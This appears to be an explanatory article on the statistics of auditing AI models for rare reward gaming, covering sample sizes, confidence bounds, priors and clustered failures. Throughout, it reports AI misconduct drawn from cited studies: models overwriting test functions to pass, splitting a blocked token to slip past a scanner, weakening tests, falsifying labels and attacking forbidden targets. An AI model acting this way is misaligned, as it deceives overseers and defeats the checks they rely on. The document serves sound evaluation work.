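# Statistical power for detecting rare reward gaming with a limited audit budget

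## What an audit for rare reward gaming has to establish

Reward gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, occurs when an AI model earns a high measured reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted to measure. It arises because developers train and score models on things that are easy to measure, which are only proxies for what they care about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of a program. Developers use them as a proxy for working code, but a model can learn to pass them without writing code that works.

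Some models game their reward in a tenth of their outputs, which anyone who reads a few dozen will notice, but others do it only once in several thousand. Detecting such rare gaming is a statistical problem. Proper checks are expensive, so an auditor can check only a small share of the outputs, and that share will often contain no gaming. How many outputs the auditor needs to check, and which ones, depends on what the audit has to establish.

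### A model that rewrites its own test

Researchers have built a training environment that shows a very simple form of gaming, using medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. The environment grades each solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`, which holds the test cases. The prompt mentions the function's name and little else about it. The researchers deliberately left a loophole that lets a solution replace the original `run_tests()` by defining its own. If the new version checks nothing, the solution passes even if its code is wrong.

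The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, in this environment. Before training, it used or attempted the trick in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end about 79% of its answers to separate evaluation problems passed only the model's own version of the tests. In another 14%, the model overwrote the function but also solved the problem. An auditor has to decide beforehand whether to count that 14%. By the definition above, these answers are not gamed, because the model solved the problem. An auditor who cares about what the model is inclined to do might still count them, and would then report 93% instead of 79%.

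Reward gaming is easy to detect in this environment, because the researchers have the original tests and can run every answer against them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward gaming by coding agents, uses a similar method. The agent can read and edit every file in its directory, including the visible tests, but a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, are withheld. An agent that copies the expected answers from the visible file will normally fail the hidden tests.

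Deployed outputs come with no hidden tests. If a user asks an agent to repair a fault in a payment system and the agent replies that all tests pass, the measured reward is the same whether the agent repaired the fault or wrote code that detects the tests. To tell which happened, someone has to work out what the user wanted, read the changes, and write tests that the agent has not seen. Those tests also have to cover the particular way the agent might have cheated. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own code over many steps, one grader tests an interpreter for the programming language Lua. An interpreter whose `assert` command never fails would run every ordinary test program to completion and look correct, so the grader includes programs that must stop with an error. On tasks that reward fast code, the graders generate inputs at grading time and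 use different ones for correctness and for speed, because otherwise a function could store its answers during the first check and return them in the second.

An *audit* is an expensive check, by an expert or a stronger test, that determines whether one output is gamed. A *hit* is an audited output found to be gamed. A *monitor* is a cheap automatic check, often another language model, that gives every output a suspicion score. A *flagged output* is one with a score above a chosen threshold.

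### Why low rates matter at volume

GitHub counted 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) in September 2026 that began with an AI agent's first draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was roughly six times the number in March, and over the same months the agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to above 40%. If, for illustration, one in 2,000 of September's agent drafts were gamed, the month would have brought 55,000 gamed changes.

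Much lower rates matter too when a model has enough users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query will happen once a day on average if a model receives a million queries a day. People now send language models billions of queries a day.

Gaming at a rate of about one in 2,000 occurs in real products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a form of it in ChatGPT that they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. They found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 assistant turns with GPT-5.4, or 0.035%. The count comes from an automated grader rather than human experts, so it includes any mistakes the grader made.

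### The pool, the unit and the rate

The *gaming rate* is the fraction of outputs in a stated pool, or from a stated process, that are gamed. The rate has no clear meaning unless the audit specifies the pool or process and what counts as one output.

An auditor of coding agents can count outputs, rollouts (a *rollout* is one complete attempt by a model at one task), tasks or users, and the figures differ widely. If 0.05% of outputs are gamed and these are spread evenly across users, a user who receives 100 outputs has about a 5% chance of getting at least one gamed output. Angell and colleagues measured a similar gap for harmful replies. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with safety training. When they took one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When they drew 10,000 random replies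 to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

Studies of coding agents often count whole sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 real sessions, found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the sessions in SWE-chat, a public dataset. Monitor evasion means that the agent weakened tests or review without the user's permission. The 0.035% rate for calculator hacking is per turn, and a single session can contain hundreds of actions, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

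A unit can also be too small to show the gaming. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, instead of solving a problem as it was supposed to, tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation backend. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them while the program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so an auditor who sampled single actions might have passed all of them.

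A fixed pool of logged outputs contains an exact number of gamed ones, which an auditor with an unlimited budget could find by checking every output. But the process that produced the pool (a model with its settings, tools and users) has only a probability of gaming. Its next million outputs will contain a somewhat different number of gamed ones even if the process stays the same, and it usually changes. In the LeetCode environment, a single training run raised the rate of gaming from under 0.1% to 79%.

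Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave after release. They took real conversations from the deployment of GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in each, and used the rate of each behaviour in those replies as the forecast. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the production system. A larger sample from the same simulation would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. An audit of logged outputs supports a claim about those outputs, and extending that claim to next month's outputs requires a separate argument that they will be similar.

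### A million outputs and a thousand audits

Suppose a company has logged 1,000,000 outputs from its coding agent, one per rollout. Of these, 500 (0.05%) are gamed, but the auditor does not know that. The budget covers 1,000 expert audits. A monitor has flagged 10,000 of the outputs, including 400 of the 500 gamed ones.

This monitor is good. It catches 80% of the gamed outputs (its *sensitivity*) and clears about 99% of the clean ones (its *specificity*). Even so, 96% of the outputs it flags are clean, because clean outputs far outnumber gamed ones. It also misses 100 gamed outputs, which remain among the 990,000 it did not flag.

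Suppose the auditor ignores the monitor and draws 1,000 outputs at random. The sample will contain 0.5 gamed outputs on average, and the chance that it contains any is 39%. In the other 61% of cases, the audit comes back clean even though the pool contains 500 gamed outputs. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the pool has no gaming, because that result is certain in a pool with no gaming and likely in this one too.

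The *power* of an audit plan is the probability that it reaches its intended finding at a given true gaming rate. If this plan is meant to find at least one gamed output, its power is 39% when 0.05% of the outputs are gamed. If 0.5% were gamed, the same 1,000 audits would have a power above 99%.

*Confidence* describes how reliable an auditor's method is for making statements about the rate of gaming. If a method gives upper limits at 95% confidence, then over many audits at least 95% of those limits will lie at or above the true rate. The method won't necessarily find gaming 95% of the time, though people often confuse confidence with the probability of detection. A small audit can produce a valid upper limit at 95% confidence, but the limit will be too high to be of much use.

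### Four goals with different demands

An auditor may want to find one instance of gaming, estimate its rate, compare two models, or show that the rate is below some threshold. A sample large enough for one of these goals can be far too small for another.

Finding an instance is usually the least demanding goal. One confirmed hit proves that the model games its reward, and a developer who wants examples for correcting the training may need only a handful. The auditor can look wherever gaming seems most likely. In the invented case, 1,000 audits drawn at random from the flagged outputs would produce about 40 hits, while 1,000 drawn from the whole pool would more often than not produce none. But the auditor can only find gaming that occurs in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million;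 the chance is a little under 10%.

Estimating the rate requires more care. Finding 40 gamed outputs among 1,000 flagged ones does not mean that 4% of the pool is gamed, because the auditor checked only outputs the monitor had flagged. A random sample avoids this bias, but gives a very coarse estimate when gaming is this rare. With 1,000 audits, each hit adds 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate can be 0%, 0.1% or 0.2%, but never the true rate of 0.05%.

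To compare two models, the auditor needs two estimates, and both contain error. Suppose one model games in 0.05% of its outputs and another in 0.1%, and the auditor checks 1,000 random outputs from each. The worse model will show more hits only about 47% of the time. The two will tie 35% of the time, mostly at zero, and the better model will look worse the remaining 18%. Larger samples reduce this error, but they don't correct for differences in the kind of work each model was given. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives results for separate models but treats comparisons between them as unreliable, because each model had run on a different, non-random part of the data and one may have had harder work.

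To show that the rate is below a threshold, an audit has to treat the absence of gamed outputs in its sample as evidence. Suppose fewer than 0.1% of a company's outputs are gamed, and the company wants to prove it. Finding no gaming in 1,000 random outputs would not be enough, because an audit of that size would also find none 37% of the time if the rate were exactly 0.1%.

Williams and colleagues made a claim of this type about GPT-5.4. Before they looked at the production data, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in its ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit then found none. The claim depended on a sample of some 700,000 items and on two assumptions: that there were at most ten new kinds to find, and that the procedure would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. The second assumption is strong, and the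 main evidence for it is that the same sort of audit, applied to older data, detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common. A sample of that size is feasible when language models do the checking, but the auditor in the invented case has only 1,000 expert audits. The practical question for that auditor is how high the gaming rate could still be if the audit finds no gaming. Statisticians have a well-known shortcut for this, the rule of three.

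## Sample sizes for a random audit

If an auditor checks n outputs at random and finds no gaming, the rule of three puts the gaming rate at no more than about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In the invented case, finding no gaming in 1,000 audited outputs gives an upper limit of 0.30%, or 3,000 outputs in a pool of a million, while the true number is 500. Zero hits is the best possible result, so no random audit of 1,000 outputs can bring the upper limit below 0.30% at this confidence.

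### Where the three comes from

Suppose a share p of the outputs are gamed. A random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, so n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.05% and n = 1,000, that is the 61% chance of a clean audit from the invented case. The chance falls as p rises, and the zero-failure bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for 1,000 audits is 0.299%. The shortcut comes from taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n. Both approximations raise the bound slightly, so they are conservative.

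For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05. Its logarithm is −4.605, so the bound becomes 4.6/n, and a thousand clean audits give a limit of 0.46%. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006), a paper on checking election results, suggests rounding 4.6 up to a "Rule of Five" because it is easier to remember.

The same equation gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit at a chosen rate p: n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). If 0.05% of outputs are gamed, the auditor needs 5,990 audits, about six times the budget. A 99% chance requires 9,209. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires a sample large enough to contain three gamed outputs on average.

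The size of the pool does not appear in the formula. Rivest compares the problem to drawing from well-mixed sand in which a fixed share of the grains are black. A handful will probably contain a black grain whether it comes from a cup or a beach. An auditor with ten million outputs therefore needs no more audits than one with a million if both want to detect the same rate of gaming.

The rule became known through medicine. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), Hanley and Lippman-Hand use the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive the new one has had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, so the clean record doesn't show that the new agent is safer. In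 *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues made the same point to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of endoscopic operations. They recommend the rule for samples larger than 30. At 30 it gives an upper limit of 10%, compared with an exact limit of 9.5%, and the gap widens for smaller samples.

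### What the 95% means

If the true rate were 0.30% or higher, at most 5% of random audits of this size would produce no hits.

The probability that a pool with a clean audit is below the 0.299% bound need not be 95%. It depends on how common bad models were to begin with, which the auditor needs to know or assume. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 random outputs from each of 1,000 models, of which 990 game in 0.30% of their outputs and ten never do. About 49 of the 990 will have clean audits, as will all ten of the others. The bound is then wrong for 49 of the 59 models with clean audits, or 83%. The method still meets its 95% confidence level, because it gives a wrong bound for only 49 of the 1,000 models audited.

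This also matters when a company can choose among models. Suppose it runs 1,000 fresh audits on each of 20 saved versions of a model, all with a gaming rate of 0.30%. There is a 64% chance that the audits find no gaming in at least one version. If the company releases that version and reports only its audit, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The 0.30% figure is an upper limit on the rate of gaming, not a best guess at it. The audit would have given the same limit if the pool had contained no gaming. The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent, that the experts recognise every gamed output they see, and that the auditor fixed the number of audits in advance.

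### Limits when the audit finds gaming

The rule of three applies only when an audit finds no gamed outputs, and in the invented case the auditor has a 30% chance of finding exactly one. Clopper and Pearson published a method in 1934 that extends the same reasoning to any number of gamed outputs. If the audit finds x, the upper limit is the gaming rate at which an audit would find x or fewer only 5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which it would find x or more only 5% of the time.

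The exact limits come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of hits in n independent draws. When gaming is rare, the simpler Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer. Write m for the average number of hits that an audit of this size would produce. The upper limit after x hits is the m that solves

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^x/x!) = 0.05

divided by the number of audits. For zero, one, two and three hits, m is 3.00, 4.74, 6.30 and 7.75. After 1,000 audits the upper limits are therefore 0.30%, 0.47%, 0.63% and 0.77%.

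One hit in 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.1%, twice the true rate in the invented pool. The lower limit is 0.005% and the upper limit is 0.47%, more than 90 times the lower. Each limit has 95% confidence by itself. Many papers instead report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side and is therefore wider, running from 0.0025% to 0.56% for the same result. With no hits, the upper end of a two-sided interval is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, so readers comparing published bounds need to check which kind they are.

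The usual formula for a margin of error, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, fails when there are no hits because it gives a rate of zero with a margin of zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that clinical studies that saw no adverse events did not commonly report an interval. Clopper-Pearson limits avoid this problem, but with no hits they can only limit the rate from above. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a major limitation for testing language models. When harmful outputs are rare, getting a lower limit above zero can take a very large number of samples.

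An auditor who wants to estimate the rate needs still more hits. The margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of hits. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within half its value in either direction takes about 15 hits, or 31,000 random audits. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that the number of samples needed for a fixed relative precision is inversely proportional to the rate. Measuring a model that games a tenth as often therefore takes ten times as many audits.

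### Why a zero-failure plan fails good models

Suppose a company wants to show that its model games in fewer than 0.1% of its outputs. If a single gamed output in the sample fails the model, the company needs to audit 2,995 outputs. This plan protects users well, since a model at exactly 0.1% would pass only 5% of the time. But it also often fails models that meet the standard. A model at 0.05%, half the permitted rate, passes just 22% of the time, and a model at 0.01% still fails about a quarter of the time.

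Election auditors have the same problem. In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest work out how many voting precincts officials must recount to detect tampering that could have changed the result. If changing the result takes ten corrupted precincts, an audit that reliably detects tampering in ten will usually also detect it in nine, too few to change the result. Aslam et al. therefore treat finding a corrupted precinct as a reason for a wider investigation, not as proof that the declared winner lost.

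An auditor can fail fewer good models by allowing some hits and taking a larger sample. The multipliers above give the sample size needed to hold the chance of passing a model with a 0.1% gaming rate to 5%. If one hit is allowed, the auditor needs 4.74/0.001, or about 4,740 audits.

| Hits allowed | Audits needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a model at 0.05% passes | Chance that a model at 0.01% passes |
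|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

Allowing the first extra hit raises the very good model's chance of passing a lot, but it helps the model at 0.05% much less, because a rate of 0.05% is hard to distinguish from 0.1% with so few hits. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the plan has to allow up to 12 hits in about 19,400 audits. A company that expects its model to be only slightly better than the standard should therefore budget for a far larger audit than the rule of three suggests.

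Factories have long used plans of this kind. Dodge and Romig developed tables for them in the 1930s so that inspectors could accept or reject a batch of goods by checking a sample.

The auditor has to choose the number of permitted hits before starting. Suppose the plan is 2,995 audits with no hits allowed, but one hit turns up, so the auditor extends the plan to 4,740 audits and allows one hit. A model with a gaming rate of exactly 0.1% can now pass at either stage, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. An audit can be extended validly, but only if its design accounts for the possible extension from the start.

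### Small pools

The formulas so far assume the auditor returns each output to the pool before drawing the next. In practice, nobody audits the same output twice, so the auditor needs fewer outputs. The reduction can be large in a pool of a few thousand, but it is small in a pool of a million, where a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500 gamed outputs requires 5,973 outputs instead of 5,990.

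Call the pool size N and the number of gamed outputs b. The audit misses all b of them only if every one falls among the N − n outputs that nobody checks. The first does so with probability (N − n)/N, the second with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The product of these b terms is the exact chance of a clean audit. Finding the smallest n that brings it down to 5% normally takes a computer, and Aslam and colleagues wanted a formula that election officials could use with a pocket calculator. They replaced the changing denominators by their average, N − (b − 1)/2, and solved for the sample size:

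n = (N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/b))

The result is provably never too small, and at 95% confidence it is never more than three audits too large. In tests on many pools of up to 10,000 objects, it was never more than one audit too large.

Suppose a team has 5,000 outputs and wants to rule out, with 95% confidence, that five or more are gamed, a rate of 0.1%. The formula gives 2,253 audits, while the rule of three gives 3,000. The formula's number is lower because it accounts for the sample being almost half of the pool. Ruling out a single gamed output would take 4,750 audits, or 95% of the pool, because the chance of finding that output equals the share of the pool audited.

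Rules such as "audit 1% of everything" work badly because they give almost no protection in a small pool and a great deal in a large one. In the pool of 5,000, a 1% audit covers 50 outputs and has about a 5% chance of finding at least one of five gamed outputs. In the pool of a million, it covers 10,000 outputs and has a 95% chance of finding at least one of 300 gamed outputs.

The small-pool formula supports claims only about the pool. Even if the team audited all 5,000 outputs and found no gaming, the model that wrote them could still have a gaming rate of up to 0.06%.

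### Using what the auditor already knows

Many people want to know the probability that the rate is below some value. A confidence limit does not provide this. Bayesian statistics can, but the auditor first has to state a *prior*, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the audit. The audit results then update the prior into a *posterior*, which describes how likely each rate is afterwards.

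The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), because it is simple to update. After x hits in n audits, it becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The prior works much like an earlier audit of a + b outputs that found a hits, so an auditor can see how much weight it carries.

Auditors who do not want to favour any answer often choose a prior that is supposed to carry little information. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 1,000 clean audits, it gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.30%, almost exactly the limit from the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on rates near 0% and near 100%, and gives a limit of 0.19%. The limit approaches zero as the prior's two parameters, a and b, do. The choice of prior largely determines the limit when audits find no hits, though these priors would give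 nearly identical limits if there were many.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no prior is neutral when no events have been observed. The priors proposed as neutral all put half their weight on rates above 50%, which nobody expects of a rare event. They recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. For the contrast agent, they choose one with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% by the rule of three.

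Winkler and colleagues also argue that a cautious limit can be reckless when used in a further calculation. In their example, one author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the test's false-positive rate puts her chance of having the disorder below 2%, because a higher false-positive rate makes it more likely that her result was an error. Using the average of their posterior instead puts her chance at about 5%. The upper limit is therefore the less cautious choice for a doctor trying not to miss the disease.

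By contrast, *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) defends the uniform prior. It finds that, of the common priors meant to carry little information, only the uniform prior and one by Zellner agree with the rule of three. *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2017) extends the defence to outcomes with more than two categories, and argues that a rival prior is inadequate when some counts are zero. Browne's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* argues, against Winkler and colleagues, that an investigator who is unwilling to use a prior will still want the ordinary confidence limit. *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023) takes the opposite view, having found no acceptable treatment of zero counts in classical statistics.

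The main problem with an informed prior is where the information comes from. Suppose a company has audited an earlier model and believes the new one is similar, so it adopts the prior Beta(1, 1999), which is worth about one hit in 2,000 audits. After 1,000 clean audits of the new model, the 95% limit is 0.10% instead of 0.30%, but two thirds of the evidence for that limit comes from the old model. The new model may behave quite differently, as the LeetCode model did after a single training run. A company auditing its own model also has a reason to prefer an optimistic prior. An informed prior is reasonable for internal decisions, but a claim to outsiders should include the plain zero-failure bound, so that readers can see what the new audits show alone.

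Bayesian reasoning also corrects a common misuse of the rule of three, which is to treat its limit on the average number of hits as a limit on the actual number. After 1,000 clean audits, the chance that the next 1,000 will contain at most three hits is below 95%, because the actual number varies around the average. Tuyl and colleagues put the chance between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of events in a second sample of the same size. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at most four hits is about 97%.

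In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson object that 3/n describes only the worst case, and propose 2/(5n) as a single best guess. For 1,000 clean audits that is 0.04%, which happens to be close to the true rate in the invented pool. But they also use the formula for comparisons, where it can mislead. In one of their examples, 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in an avoidable death, and a hospital that changed its procedures has had none in 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they read as a sign of improvement. But if the hospital's rate were still 1%, it would have a 61% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths in 50 patients. The estimate may help with planning, but it cannot show that one model games less than another.

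### Zero counts in published evaluations

Developers and researchers now often report that a model misbehaved in none of their tests. If they also report the number of tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the misbehavior rate. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an anti-scheming study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 rollouts. The upper limit is 0.107%, or about one rollout in 930. A model that misgraded in 0.05% of rollouts would still have shown no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts 25% of the time.

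They had the same difficulty in their own work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and wanted to know whether this made insecure code rarer. When they sampled 2,000 rollouts each from the original and fine-tuned models, they typically found no failures. This indicated that both failure rates were below 0.15%, but not which was lower. Determining that by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand rollouts.

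Some findings of zero reward gaming come from much smaller samples. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offer shortcuts, such as reading an answer from a file meant for the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts. Thaman gives an upper limit of 1.3% for both, which matches a two-sided interval for about 275 scored attempts per model. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took shortcuts in 0.6% of attempts, so they could have the same underlying rate as the two models that took none.

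The limit also applies only to the kind of task tested. On harder versions, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts in 1.8% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 1.2%. Thaman warns that neither increase is statistically significant alone, though none of the 13 models did better on the harder tasks. Thaman also reviewed 50 runs that the automatic classifier had not flagged and found no missed shortcuts. The classifier could still be missing shortcuts in up to 5.8% of unflagged runs, which is more than the rate reported for eight of the 13 models.

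OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a zero count from a larger sample. OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour. The monitor gave no task the highest grade, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The upper limit on the rate of such flags is therefore 0.0055%, or about one task in 18,000. The monitor gave the next grade down to 34 tasks, or 0.063%, with a two-sided interval of 0.043% to 0.088%.

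The system card also reports tests by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, in which the model labelled data for a simulated research project. The model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The upper limit on the rate for the second set is 0.015%, far below the lower end of the interval for the ordinary runs, 0.10%, so the difference between the two sets is real. Apollo nevertheless doubts that low rates in its tests are much evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

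Readers cannot calculate a limit for other zeros in the same release because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, does not give the number of attempts. It lists a rate of 0.00% for attempts to get around a safety check, against 0.29% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding a rate of 0.29% would take 1,032 clean attempts. The announcement also lists 0.0% for attacks on a decoy system that the model was not supposed to touch, against 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The missing number matters less there, because even five clean attempts would exclude a rate that high.

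OpenAI cautions that the decoy result does not show that the model would respect limits elsewhere, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests support this caution. In simulated cybersecurity challenges whose rules did not mention internet access, the same model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500.

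## When gaming is concentrated in a few tasks

The rule of three assumes that the chance of every audited output being clean is the chance of one output being clean, raised to the power of the number of audits. This is correct only if the draws are independent and each has the same chance of being gamed. Drawing outputs at random from a fixed pool comes close enough to meeting these conditions, even if every gamed output in the pool came from one task. The rule fails when an auditor picks a few tasks and checks many rollouts of each, or uses the result to make a claim about other tasks or a newer version of the model.

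Suppose the million outputs in the invented case come from 10,000 tasks with 100 rollouts each, and the 500 gamed outputs are all the rollouts of just five tasks. An auditor who draws 1,000 outputs at random still has a 39% chance of finding gaming. A second auditor, who picks ten tasks at random and checks all 100 rollouts of each, also audits 1,000 outputs but has only a 0.5% chance of including one of the five gamed tasks. If the second audit finds no gaming, the 0.30% upper limit does not apply, because the auditor sampled only ten tasks. Ten clean tasks are compatible with models gaming as many as 26% of all tasks.

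### Why gamed outputs cluster

A model can game a task only if the task has a loophole. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) measured how common loopholes are in benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. The researchers told agents to look for ways to pass each task's checks without solving it, and used a language model to discard runs that had solved the task honestly. The agents succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 13 of 89. Tricks such as reading answers from an unguarded file or replacing a system program with a wrapper script worked on many tasks. Tasks with similar graders can therefore share a loophole, so even separate tasks are not always independent draws.

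A single model's gaming rate can also differ widely between tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and on one of those problems o3 eventually gamed every run. METR thinks the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder.

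Agents that can see one another's work are not independent, even on different tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When agents started a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. A sample of outputs from before the discovery would have revealed little about the outputs from half an hour later.

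Model updates break the assumption of a constant rate. Suppose an auditor finds no gaming in 1,000 outputs, of which 900 came from an old version of the model and 100 from the current one. The 0.30% limit still applies to the mixture. For the current version alone, the auditor has only 100 clean audits, so the limit is 3.0%.

### Four hits from one task

*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes how the developers of Occamy-1.0, a small model for office and coding work, audited 4,352 of its rollouts for gaming. Automatic detectors first screened the rollouts for signs such as tampering with the grader or an unusually high reward for little work. Reviewers then read each rollout in the context of its task, and every suspicious case got a second, independent review. The team confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the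 evaluation. It confirmed four cases, all from repeated runs of the same task.

All four hits in the 4,352 rollouts came from one exploitable task, so they are not independent. Treating the rollouts as independent would give a rate of 0.09%, with limits of 0.03% and 0.21%. If, for illustration, the rollouts came from 272 tasks with 16 runs each, the estimated share of exploitable tasks would be 1 in 272, with an upper limit of 1.7%. The rollout rate also depends on how often each task was run. Running the exploitable task twice as often would roughly double the number of hits, even with the same model and tasks.

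The Accio Team concludes that gaming at this model's scale comes mainly from defects in tasks and graders rather than from strategic deception by the model. The concentration of gaming is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model inclined to game whenever it could would also game only the tasks with a loophole, and this audit may have included only one such task.

Training can make the concentration worse. The team describes a task whose required tool did not work. A model could still pass by reading the service's database directly. Developers often choose training tasks by how often a model passes them, so a task like this can get into the training set, where the model earns rewards for the exploit. The team therefore applies the same safeguards when it selects training data as it does during training.

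### Three limits from one zero count

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 long software tasks, such as writing a C compiler from scratch. Each of the 13 configurations, a model combined with particular agent software, ran five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 rollouts, or 65 per task.

A language model gave every rollout a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had attempted something like an exploit, such as probing the grader. A score of at least 0.85 meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. The exploit was successful if that work also passed the grader. Only successful exploits count as reward gaming here, because work that fails the grader earns no reward.

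Agents made an attempt in 13.8% of the rollouts and submitted a bypass in 10.2% (132 rollouts). None of the 132 succeeded. The judge can miss exploits that leave no trace, so the true numbers may be higher.

The rates differed greatly between models. Among the four models with 200 rollouts each, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, Kimi K2.6 in 5.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Without GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the overall rate would fall from 10.2% to 4.0%. Ten of the 20 tasks had no bypasses. In a closer study of 526 failed rollouts on ten tasks, Desai and colleagues attributed 81 failures to reward hacking. Two tasks accounted for 44 of these, and two others had none.

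None of the 1,300 rollouts produced a successful exploit. If the rollouts are treated as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.23%. This limit applies specifically to the average success rate if the same configurations try the same 20 tasks again. It remains valid when success rates differ between those tasks, because for a given average rate, uneven rates make zero successes less likely.

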